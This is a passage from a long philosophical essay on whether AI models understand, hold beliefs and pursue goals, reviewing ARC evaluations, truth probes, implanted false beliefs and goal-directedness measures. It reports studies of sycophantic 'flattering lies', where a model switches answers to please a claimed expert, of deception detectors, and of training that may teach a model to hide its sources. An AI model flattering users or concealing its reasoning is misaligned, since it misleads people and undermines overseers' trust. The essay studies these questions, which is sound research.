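The standard example is letter counting, where models became notorious for miscounting the *r*'s in "strawberry". But a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Its mistake is then more like a failure to see the letters clearly than an inability to count.

Owen may fairly worry that such excuses are always available. An excuse is useful only if it can be tested. If tokens are the problem, the model should count correctly when the letters are separated by spaces, and if it still fails, the excuse is wrong. Cappelen and Dever give a similar example. ChatGPT produced an elaborate series of crossings for a farmer with a fox, a chicken and some grain, although in this version of the puzzle the boat was large enough for all of them. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that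 the puzzle was a familiar one, it put everything in the boat. It could evidently solve the problem, but a user who doesn't suspect a mistake won't think to add the warning. It would therefore be rash to rely on this ability in an unsupervised agent.

Performance can also make a system look better than it is. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier ARC-style puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for the rule as well as the finished grid. With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77 per cent of them right, slightly more than the 73 per cent for people, who saw pictures. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top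 and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the arbitrary number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

With pictures, o3's score fell to 6 per cent, or 29 per cent when it could also run Python code. Many of the rules that the models gave for pictures were still the intended ones, but the models had trouble applying them and often got even the size of the grid wrong. On these puzzles, the score alone understated the models' grasp of the rules with pictures and overstated it in the other format.

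### Human errors and human standards

People make some of the same mistakes as models. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Early models often did the same. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this *Moses illusion* with an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models have kept giving it even in versions where the surgeon is explicitly male. Both answers seem to come from matching a question too quickly to a familiar one, and we don't conclude from the Moses illusion that people can't understand questions.

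Cappelen and Dever go further and call it a *performance–existence fallacy* to treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend them, but we don't doubt that they have beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few blunders that a system has no mind, but it is much too strong as a general rule. If poor performance were never evidence against a capacity, the tutor would have no reason to worry about his student.

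Owen's better reply is that the pattern of errors can distinguish between explanations. People and models may both average about two-thirds on a set of riddles, but if people go wrong by missing tricks and models by seeing tricks that aren't there, their errors probably have different causes. The riddle experiment seems to be good evidence of this, because the Moses illusion suggests that people would fall for the altered riddles too, and they mostly didn't.

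This comparison is flawed because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorised many of them. The Moses illusion also depends on knowing the story. A fair comparison would teach people the original riddles first and give them the altered versions a week later. If people then invented tricks as often as the models did, what each had memorised would explain the original difference. If they didn't, Owen's explanation would be much stronger. For the models alone, the evidence from memorised riddles already supports his explanation.

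Cappelen and Dever also compare strange errors to the systematic mistakes that human vision makes in abnormal conditions. A hollow mask can look like a solid face, but we don't say that a person who is fooled by it can't see. Perhaps what is normal for a model depends on its training, so that a puzzle that seems easy to us is an abnormal case for it. This may well be true, but if "normal for a model" means "close to its training examples", it is the same view as that of the careful sceptic described by Millière and Buckner, who thinks that models succeed on tasks close to their training examples and become unreliable further away.

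Millière and Rathkopf warn of a different bias, the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it is unhuman. The researchers who graded the ConceptARC rules could call Gemini's rule less general without this bias. The rule depended on arbitrary colour numbers, so it would select different objects if someone renumbered the colours, while "remove the top and bottom objects" would not. The same objection would apply if a person had proposed the rule. If an unhuman rule selected the same objects after every such change, denying that it was general just because it was strange would show the bias.

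### New questions and narrow abilities

Experimenters write new questions because a model may have been trained on the old ones. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the ConceptARC concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. The models they tested averaged 54 per cent on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31 per cent on the new ones. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the new puzzles also differ from the originals in design. In the counting puzzles, for example, the answer appears as coloured stripes laid over the grid, which may be harder to produce than the separate bars of the original.

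It is also unclear how new a question has to be to test understanding. Changing the names in a story about false beliefs hardly makes it new, though changing the plot might. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people also do better on familiar problems, and that much of what we call creativity rearranges things people have met before. If only wholly unfamiliar tasks counted, most students could show little understanding of what they have been taught.

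The new puzzles have ten test grids each, so they can show whether a model has a rule or only part of one. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model in the experiment, solved at least one grid on 93 per cent of the puzzles and all ten on only 23 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models don't apply the rules consistently. That is true, but if the model's average accuracy of 63 per cent had applied independently to every grid, it would have solved all ten on only about 1 per cent of puzzles. It seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. The experiment covered only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial ones would do.

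Whether this amounts to understanding "inside and outside" depends on how finely we define the capacity, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the *specificity problem*. A demanding definition of understanding includes features of human thought that may be irrelevant, while even a chess computer meets a very loose one. The same experiment suggests that scores alone can't settle the question. A small network with about 18 million weights, trained on 24 examples of each puzzle, solved all ten grids on 58 per cent of the puzzles, more than any of the large models. But it needed training on every rule it used, so few people would say that it understands containment better than the large models do. A pupil who can learn a new rule from three examples has an ability that this network lacks, even if she makes more mistakes.

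Cappelen and Dever suggest a useful way to choose a definition after a failure. A gang hires a safecracker, and he can't open the first safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the gang can attribute this narrower ability to him and choose its banks accordingly. If the gang can say only that he can go through the motions of safecracking, it has fallen back on a claim that is true but doesn't help it choose banks.

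Ruth could answer Owen in the same way. Suppose the agent repairs faults caused by missing files, however the message describes them, but handles faults caused by two programs writing to one file at once badly. A programmer who is told "It understands the first kind of error and not the second" knows which jobs to give the agent. The programmer could not work that out from "It partly understands errors" or "It doesn't really understand them".

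### A standard announced in advance

ARC is a good test of how people respond when AI systems succeed, because its creator, François Chollet, said beforehand what it was for. He introduced it in 2019 as a measure of "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". The puzzles rely on ideas people have very early in life, such as objects, number and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little.

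For five years, programs fell well short of the standard. Beger and colleagues recount that a 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85 per cent on a private set of 100 puzzles, and the best entry scored about 54 per cent. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of o3 scored 76 per cent on a different hidden set, and 88 per cent with more computation. People averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and did not discount it because a machine had achieved it.

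Harder versions of the test followed. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. Making a harder test is reasonable if the aim is to keep measuring progress, since a test that every model passes can't be used to tell the best ones apart. But the existence of a harder test is no reason to withdraw the credit given for passing the earlier one.

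Anyone who took o3's 3 per cent as evidence against abstract reasoning also has to give GPT-5.6 Sol some credit for its 92.5 per cent. This follows from the rules of probability. Let U be the claim that a system has the ability in question:

> P(U) = P(pass) × P(U, if it passes) + P(fail) × P(U, if it fails)

Suppose Owen thinks, before the test, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has the ability and a 40 per cent chance that it will pass. If a failure would lower his 30 per cent to 10, then a pass has to raise it to 60, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. So if he counts failure as evidence against the ability, he must count a pass as evidence for it, though he can still consistently hold that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and so remain well short of certainty.

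### Raising the standard after a success

He can lower the 60 per cent again if he learns something about how the model passed. For example, some of the researchers who worked on ConceptARC changed what they measured as models improved. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) took low scores as evidence of a large gap between models and people. When o3 overtook the human average on the text version, Mitchell and her colleagues also began to grade the rules that models gave for their answers, and reported that high scores could overestimate the models' competence. An unfriendly reader might see this as a "no true Scotsman" move, in which the standard is changed to protect the original conclusion.

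The comparison would be unfair. Mitchell had warned in 2021, before the models succeeded, that programs might outscore people by exploiting shortcuts. The people who took the original test in 2023 had already written down their rules, which gave the researchers a human standard to compare with. Grading the rules also gave the models more credit on pictures, so someone who only wanted to deny that they "really" understand would be unlikely to choose that criterion. That result also casts some doubt on the 2023 paper, which had treated the very poor scores of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, as further evidence of a gap in abstract reasoning.

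The five uses in *PotARCin* are less well justified as a standard for understanding. It is reasonable to expect someone who has grasped a rule to be able to recognise and repair examples of it, but nobody has measured how many people can manage all five uses. For the 50 new puzzles, the researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way. If most people who solve a puzzle also fail one of the other uses, the test holds models to a standard that we don't apply to people. So far, it shows that the models' abilities are uneven, but not that they are more uneven than people's.

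Ruth and Owen could avoid much of this by writing down their test before they run it. They might choose ten kinds of fault, give them first to a few programmers who everyone agrees understand error messages, and agree that the agent passes if it repairs at least as many as the weakest programmer did. If the agent passes and Owen then thinks of an eleventh kind of fault that he is sure it would get wrong, he may be right, but he should try that one on the programmers too.

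## Evidence of belief inside the model

Even if the agent passes the test that Ruth and Owen wrote down, Owen may still wonder whether its command, its answer to the programmer and the path in its script all came from one internal record of the file's location or from three separate habits. Researchers who have a network's weights can look for such a record, and they can both read and change the numbers inside the network, which nobody can do with a programmer.

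### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates the list, using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the text, so any change in the agent's belief about folder A was a change in its activations.

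A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for truth, an experimenter collects statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", labels each one true or false, and runs them through the model. She records the activations at the final full stop, because by then attention has gathered information from the whole sentence. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe calculates

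> P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where *h* is the recorded list of numbers, *μ* is the average list over the training statements, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* until the results match the labels as closely as possible. The probe never receives the sentence itself, so if it sorts new statements correctly, the activations must carry information about which ones are true. Researchers call *w* a "truth direction", since it picks out one direction in the space of possible activations.

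A system can carry information without using it. A botanist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, but this doesn't show that the tree's growth this year depends on that record. Similarly, a probe might read "folder A" from the agent's activations merely because the letter A appeared in the documentation.

To find out whether the model uses the information, experimenters change its activations while it is running and observe the output that the remaining layers produce. If we replaced the pattern for "the file is in A" with the pattern for "the file is in C", and the agent then listed folder C, we would have evidence that the pattern guided its search.

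*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of beliefs that can be read from a model's activations but don't seem to affect its output. The experimenters took two language models that make recommendations and replaced some of each model's activations with a pattern typical of a strong belief about one feature. In one model, the recommendations followed the new belief with an accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The other reached only 0.52, which suggests that it encoded beliefs but didn't use them to make recommendations. Even in the first model, a probe could still read the belief from the upper layers, where changing it no longer had this effect.

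### A network that plays Othello

The best-known early example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A move can flip the opponent's discs, so the move that filled a square doesn't always show who holds it now. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move from the moves before it. The network learned to make legal moves. It might have done this by picking up statistical patterns in the sequences of moves or by keeping track of the board.

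A probe could recover the position from the activations with high accuracy. When the experimenters changed the activations to correspond to a different position, the network's predictions changed to match. This is much better evidence than the legal moves alone, because we would not expect a network that relied only on patterns in the sequence to respond to an altered board that no moves had produced.

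Their successful probe was itself a small neural network, and the simpler linear kind (like the one in the formula above) did badly. A complicated probe might be computing the position itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify squares as black, white or empty, while the network encodes them as *mine*, *yours* or *empty*, from the point of view of whoever moves next. Black is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones, and a linear probe for "black" can't reverse its answer on alternate turns. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that they work even for a network with only one layer.

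A failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing. A probe for "the file is in folder A" might find nothing because the agent represents something slightly different, such as "the file is where the documentation puts it".

### Four standards for a belief

Othello positions are unusually easy to study because every square has one of three states and the experimenter always knows which. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what would make an internal state belief-like in a model that processes text on all subjects. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The difficulty is telling whether a state represents truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as being widely accepted.

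*Accuracy* requires that the state match the facts on subjects where we expect the model to know them. We can test this by training a probe on some settled facts and trying it on others. But a probe that detects whether a claim is widely accepted would also pass, because experimenters can only label settled claims, and people accept most of those. States of this kind need only be right often enough to help explain the model's success, so a particular belief can still be false, like the agent's belief about folder A.

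*Coherence* requires that the state be consistent with logic and meaning. If the probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. It should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. An experimenter can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the probe shouldn't classify the number of stars in the Milky Way as both even and odd. A probe that responds to particular words will fail. A probe that tracks what is widely accepted will probably pass this test too, since what most people accept is fairly consistent.

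*Uniformity* requires that one method of decoding work across subjects. Researchers can test for it by training a probe on statements about cities and trying it on statements about numbers. This catches local substitutes for truth, such as whether a city and a country often appear together. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include this standard partly because it is useful to researchers. They say a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. That seems right, since we wouldn't deny that the programmer has beliefs if her brain stored places and numbers differently.

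*Use* requires the state to guide the model's behaviour as a belief would. In their example, a model advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. A state that correlates with truth but doesn't affect what the model does fails this requirement.

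"Widely accepted" might pass even this test, because knowing what people accept is very useful for predicting what they write. To separate truth from wide acceptance, an experimenter needs a task where the facts and popular opinion lead to different answers. Many people think bats are blind, for instance, so she could ask the model for advice on lighting a building where bats roost.

The settings-file log is one such case. The claim most closely correlated with "the file is in A" is "the documentation says that the file is in A". The empty listing showed that the first was false, while the second remained true. A probe that still read "A" after the empty listing appeared was tracking what the documentation said.

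Interventions can also mislead because, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out, a model's belief state partly overlaps with its prediction of the next token. Changing the belief may therefore change the output directly, rather than through the belief. The researchers then changed the belief in ways that left the immediate prediction alone, and still found a distinctive effect on the model's representations. With an agent, we could check whether the change also affects a script the agent writes twenty steps later.

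In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that models had too little behaviour to interpret, because they only produced text and had no robust way of affecting the world. This is much less true of coding agents. The settings-file agent was best at revising a belief, but the four standards don't cover how beliefs should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left that for later work.

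### How truth probes have fared

Herrmann and Levinstein had good reason to ask for more than accuracy, because earlier probes had scored well without detecting truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that sorted true statements from false ones very well. Their statements contained no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

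Newer work partly explains this failure. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and scored it by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements but scored about 0 on negated ones. This suggests that these probes were responding to whether the city and the country belong together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both sorts of sentence, so some of the earlier failures may have come from probing layers too early in the network.

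Even so, probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of an earlier result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark a classifier could reproduce from the wording alone. Such a classifier, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the published probes for two models scored 0.97. It is hard to see what number comparisons and Spanish translations have in common except that some of the sentences are true. Yet when the probes were trained only on "larger than" comparisons, they failed on the closely related "smaller than" comparisons, scoring 0.07 on the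 smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but barely beat guessing (about 0.55) at detecting flattering lies. To collect these lies, the experimenters asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch in its answer as a lie.

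Some of these apparent lies may be sincere answers. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics says the answer is (A), that is some reason to believe it, so a model that switches to (A) might have changed its mind. In that case, a truth probe would be correct not to flag the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on these cases did distinguish switching from keeping the original answer, but that doesn't settle whether the model still believed its original answer when it switched.

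Ying and colleagues also found a direction that worked for every subject, including the flattering answers. But pushing the activations along it made the model perform slightly worse, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident of correct answers. The model therefore didn't seem to use the most uniform representation. If a belief has to be both represented uniformly across subjects and used by the model, this model doesn't clearly have a single representation that marks everything it believes as true.

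*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) argues that models encode degrees of belief along curved surfaces, which a straight line can follow only for a short distance. If so, single directions may be the wrong thing to look for. None of this matters much for the claim about folder A, which requires only one state about one file. A model could have that state without any general marker for truth.

### Facts implanted by training

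In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false beliefs and measured how closely these behaved like its ordinary knowledge. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible ones about recent events to egregious ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of twenty that another model wrote. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true.

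They measured what they called *belief depth*. To test generality, they set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test resistance, they told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had the model look for errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They used probes to test internal similarity.

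| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged | Resembles known truths internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes, except for egregious facts | Often gives it up | Yes on an ordinary truth probe, no on a stricter one |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Rarely | Poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Yes, less so for egregious facts | Yes, except for some egregious facts | Yes on an ordinary probe, except for egregious facts; on the stricter one, only for the most plausible facts |

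For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and trained the probe to find any direction that separated true from false. It identified most of the false facts, but the researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves those facts. They found that the probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed. Their invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected the style of the documents from which the model learned a fact.

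This experiment splits "Does it really believe it?" into several questions with separate answers. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A plain yes or no would mislead someone who had to work with this model. It would be more useful to tell her that the model will use the law in calculations and reject it when reviewing a text.

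Slocum and colleagues also tested pretence, which bears on the view that a model's beliefs are only role-play. A model instructed to pretend that a fact was true answered ordinary questions as a believer would, but often gave the fact up when told to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on the invented documents mostly kept to the fact. Labelling the documents as false made little difference, except for egregious facts. Owen's "it was only playing along" can therefore be tested here, and its prediction was wrong for most of the implanted facts.

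Resistance is a questionable measure of belief, though. All the implanted facts are false, and a sensible believer should give up a false claim when shown good arguments against it. The settings-file agent dropped its belief about folder A after one empty listing, and we counted that in its favour. A better measure seems to be whether a model resists bad arguments and yields to good evidence, so the debating model should also argue against some true facts, with arguments of varying quality.

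The agent learned from text in its context that the file is in folder A, and it had no earlier beliefs about the project that this could contradict. The prompted models whose beliefs collapsed also got those beliefs from context, but they already knew how hot an oven should be.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to accept whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in training, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model scored low largely because it nearly always mentioned the source of a fact when it acted on one. That is a poor reason to deny that it had a belief, since a programmer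 who says "the documentation puts it in A" may well believe that it is there. The measure makes more sense as a test of whether the model treats a fact as its own background knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the rate in most tests. They point out that this makes the rate harder to trust as a sign of belief, because the training might have taught the model to keep quiet about its source. So they also used a tool that translates the model's activations into the words those activations make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words came up often when the original model dealt with a false fact, but in the trained models they came up about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is fairly good evidence of belief, partly because nobody had trained the model to do well on this measure. If developers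 started training for it, the measure would lose its value in the same way.

### Inferring a belief and a goal together

All these tests assume that we know roughly what the model is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this matters. Beliefs, desires and actions form what they call an "intentional triad", and if we know two we can often work out the third. Animals are easier to interpret because we have a good idea of what they want. If a dog ignores an unattended plate of food, we can infer that it hasn't noticed the plate or expects a scolding. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, so several combinations of the two may fit the same behaviour.

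The log of the settings-file agent rules out some pairs, but at least three survive:

- It believed that the file was in A and wanted to edit it.
- It suspected that the documentation was out of date and wanted to rule out A before searching elsewhere.
- It had no view about where the file was and wanted to follow the documentation step by step.

Each pair predicts that the agent will list folder A, then search the project if it finds nothing there. Ruth has been defending the first pair, but the log contains no evidence favouring it over the second.

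She could separate them by fixing the goal. For example, she could tell the agent that it can run only one command before it writes the file's path into a script, and that only the correct path counts. An agent that trusts the documentation can list A or write the path immediately, while one that doubts the documentation should use its command to search the whole project. She could test the third pair by adding a note to the documentation that the file may have moved, and checking whether the agent still follows the original steps.

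New instructions can change what an agent believes as well as what it wants. An agent told that only the correct path counts may start to wonder whether the documentation is wrong. Smith and colleagues ran into this problem when they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, and they think the prompt may have changed its belief about its own identity. When they used prompts that cast it in elaborate dramatic roles, asking it to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify as Gemini again. An experimenter may therefore be unable to tell from the prompts alone which one will change a model's belief and which will only start a role-play.

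In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single number from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it does for highly capable models. They also study how far models comply when told which payoffs to pursue, which Ruth needs to know before she relies on her instruction to fix the goal. If one number predicts the agent's choices under many different payoffs, an explanation that needs a new goal for each choice starts to look contrived.

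Some uncertainty would remain even then. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says that he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believed it was on the bed, in a coat pocket or somewhere in the bedroom. Similarly, the agent may have believed that the file was directly in A, or that it was in A or one of its subfolders, and we may find nothing that it would have done differently under one belief than under the other. This doesn't show that the agent had no belief about A, since the man certainly believed that his keycard wasn't in his hand.

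### Chalmers's thought log

A record of what was going on inside the agent before its first command could help to choose between the three pairs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to build such records. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that takes the full computational facts about an AI system and lists its most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. For the settings-file agent, part of an imaginary log might read:

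- Goal: the test passes.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): the settings file is in folder A.
- Action: list folder A.
- Judgement (credence 0.01): the settings file is in folder A.
- Goal: find the settings file.

If the first judgement had a credence of 0.3, the second pair would look better than Ruth's.

Most current methods fall well short of this. Many find concepts rather than whole propositions, and Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Finding a whole proposition isn't enough either, because "the file is in A" could be something the agent believes, wants or is only supposing. An agent that believed it would look for the file in A, while one that wanted it to be true would move the file there.

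Chalmers thinks that deciding what a state represents requires looking at both *information*, meaning what the state correlates with, and *use*, meaning what it causes. Probes test for information, and interventions test for use. He thinks the Othello experiments make a stronger case for propositional attitudes than probing alone could, because they combined both methods. An earlier method, causal tracing, relied almost entirely on use. Researchers located activations that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then changed the weights there so that the model output "Rome". The altered model even produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it's doubtful that the edit gave the model the belief that the tower is in Rome.

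Scale is another obstacle. A standard probe tests for one thing that the experimenter chose in advance, but a log has to include beliefs that nobody expected. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress by training separate probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can extract many propositions of the form "Greg lives in Italy". A software project contains far more kinds of fact than that, and Chalmers expects the full programme to take decades.

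He also proposes to log *generalised* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, partly to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. Owen could therefore accept every entry in the imaginary log and still deny that the agent believed anything, but he would have to say what was missing.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for internal signs of understanding. They consider the Othello network a compelling example of a model that updates its internal picture as the world changes. In their version of the story, an onlooker calls out moves during your Othello game, nearly all of them legal, and you later find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid showing the exact position on the board. You would naturally conclude that the onlooker was keeping track of the game.

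The agent's understanding of the error message could be tested in a similar way. An experimenter could look for an internal state that stands for the cause of the fault, stays the same when the message is reworded, and differs when another fault produces nearly the same message. If altering that state changed which repair the agent attempted, we would know more than we could learn from its success rate. The understanding would still be modest. A state that stands for "missing file" doesn't show that the agent knows why the program needs the file, just as keeping track of 64 squares doesn't require knowing why anyone would want to win.

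### Whether looking inside can discover a mental state

Cappelen and Dever argue that methods of this kind can't discover mental states, which fits their preference for starting from what users observe.

Nothing in a list of 4,096 numbers from inside a model is labelled "belief". An experimenter who calls a direction "the agent's belief about the file" has already used some idea of what beliefs do, and has usually checked the direction against what the model says and does. We could rename the direction G0034, as McDermott would suggest, and the numbers would be the same. The same applies to brain scans, because scientists could only learn which activity goes with believing something by studying people they already knew had beliefs.

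The research does have to begin this way, but it can still discover something about beliefs. Doctors first needed patients with symptoms to learn which bacterium causes tuberculosis. Once they knew, they could find the disease in people who felt well and rule it out in some people with a bad cough. Similarly, once we have described the state we are looking for without using the word "belief", it is an open question whether a particular system has it. For example, nobody could tell from the Othello network's legal moves alone whether it kept track of the board.

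How much such a discovery matters depends on one's theory of belief. For a strict interpretationist, a probe can only help predict further behaviour, so on that view Cappelen and Dever are nearly right. But representationalists, and anyone who wants to exclude Block's lookup table, need to know whether a single state in the agent serves many purposes.

An intervention could test whether a single state controls where the agent looks, what it says and what it writes. Before the agent's first command, an experimenter changes the pattern for "the file is in A" to the pattern for "the file is in C" and leaves the documentation unchanged. If the agent then lists C, names C when the programmer asks and writes C into its script, one state controlled all three actions, which counts against Owen's suggestion of separate habits. If only the spoken answer changes, Ruth has found a state that controls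 what the agent says about the file, and she will have to look elsewhere for the one that sent it to folder A.

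## Measuring goals, in experiments and in agents at work

To work out what the agent believed about folder A, Ruth had to assume she knew its goal. Her conclusion would be better supported if she had a separate test for goals, preferably one that doesn't begin by asking what the agent wants. Several researchers have tried to define pursuing a goal using only actions, their effects and probabilities.

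### Acting differently when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

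Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, which makes setting off to the left the better choice. If the mouse switches to the left once it has had time to learn about the new ice, the cheese explains its direction. If it keeps going right, its direction may have nothing to do with the cheese.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any device could. It isn't an agent on this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think a definition based only on what a system actually does might wrongly count the rock as an agent.

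They say that the mouse has to be "aware" of the change, but they also explain how to do without that mental word. The experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials and records what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. So the definition meets the first of the four requirements for a criterion, that it can be stated without the contested word.

Ruth could apply it by changing the program to read its settings from folder C instead of folder B, and noting the change in an error message. If the agent then edits the copy in C, its choice of file depends on how the edit would affect the test, whereas a fixed routine would keep editing the copy in B.

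The definition also suggests a way to test Owen's earlier idea that the agent wanted a high score rather than a passing test. Both goals would lead to the same commands as long as the score depends on the test. Kenton and colleagues distinguish an end from a means by cutting the connection between them and checking whether the system still responds to the supposed means. Ruth could have a program score the agent on how few lines it changes, whether or not the test passes, and let the agent find this out. If it stops repairing the fault, the test was only a means to the score. She would have to be careful how she told it, because an agent may treat any remark about scoring as a new instruction.

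Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues say, a system trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent, because its policy is frozen after training and wouldn't adapt to such changes. They count the system together with its training process as the agent. The settings-file agent's weights are frozen too, but it can adapt within a single run by switching from B to C, just as it can revise its belief about folder A.

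MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a general version of this difficulty in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The method in *Discovering Agents* requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, which determine how other variables behave. A system can count as an agent with these labels but not without them, and the definition of an agent doesn't specify which variables should have them.

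### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that does not use the labels. Like interpretationists, they think we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They take a possible goal, work out how a system pursuing it would behave, and measure how much better this predicts the system's choices than assuming it chooses at random. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

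A system can pursue a goal badly, so the prediction has to allow for mistakes. For a single decision, the predicted probability that the system will choose option *d* in situation *s* is

> P(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

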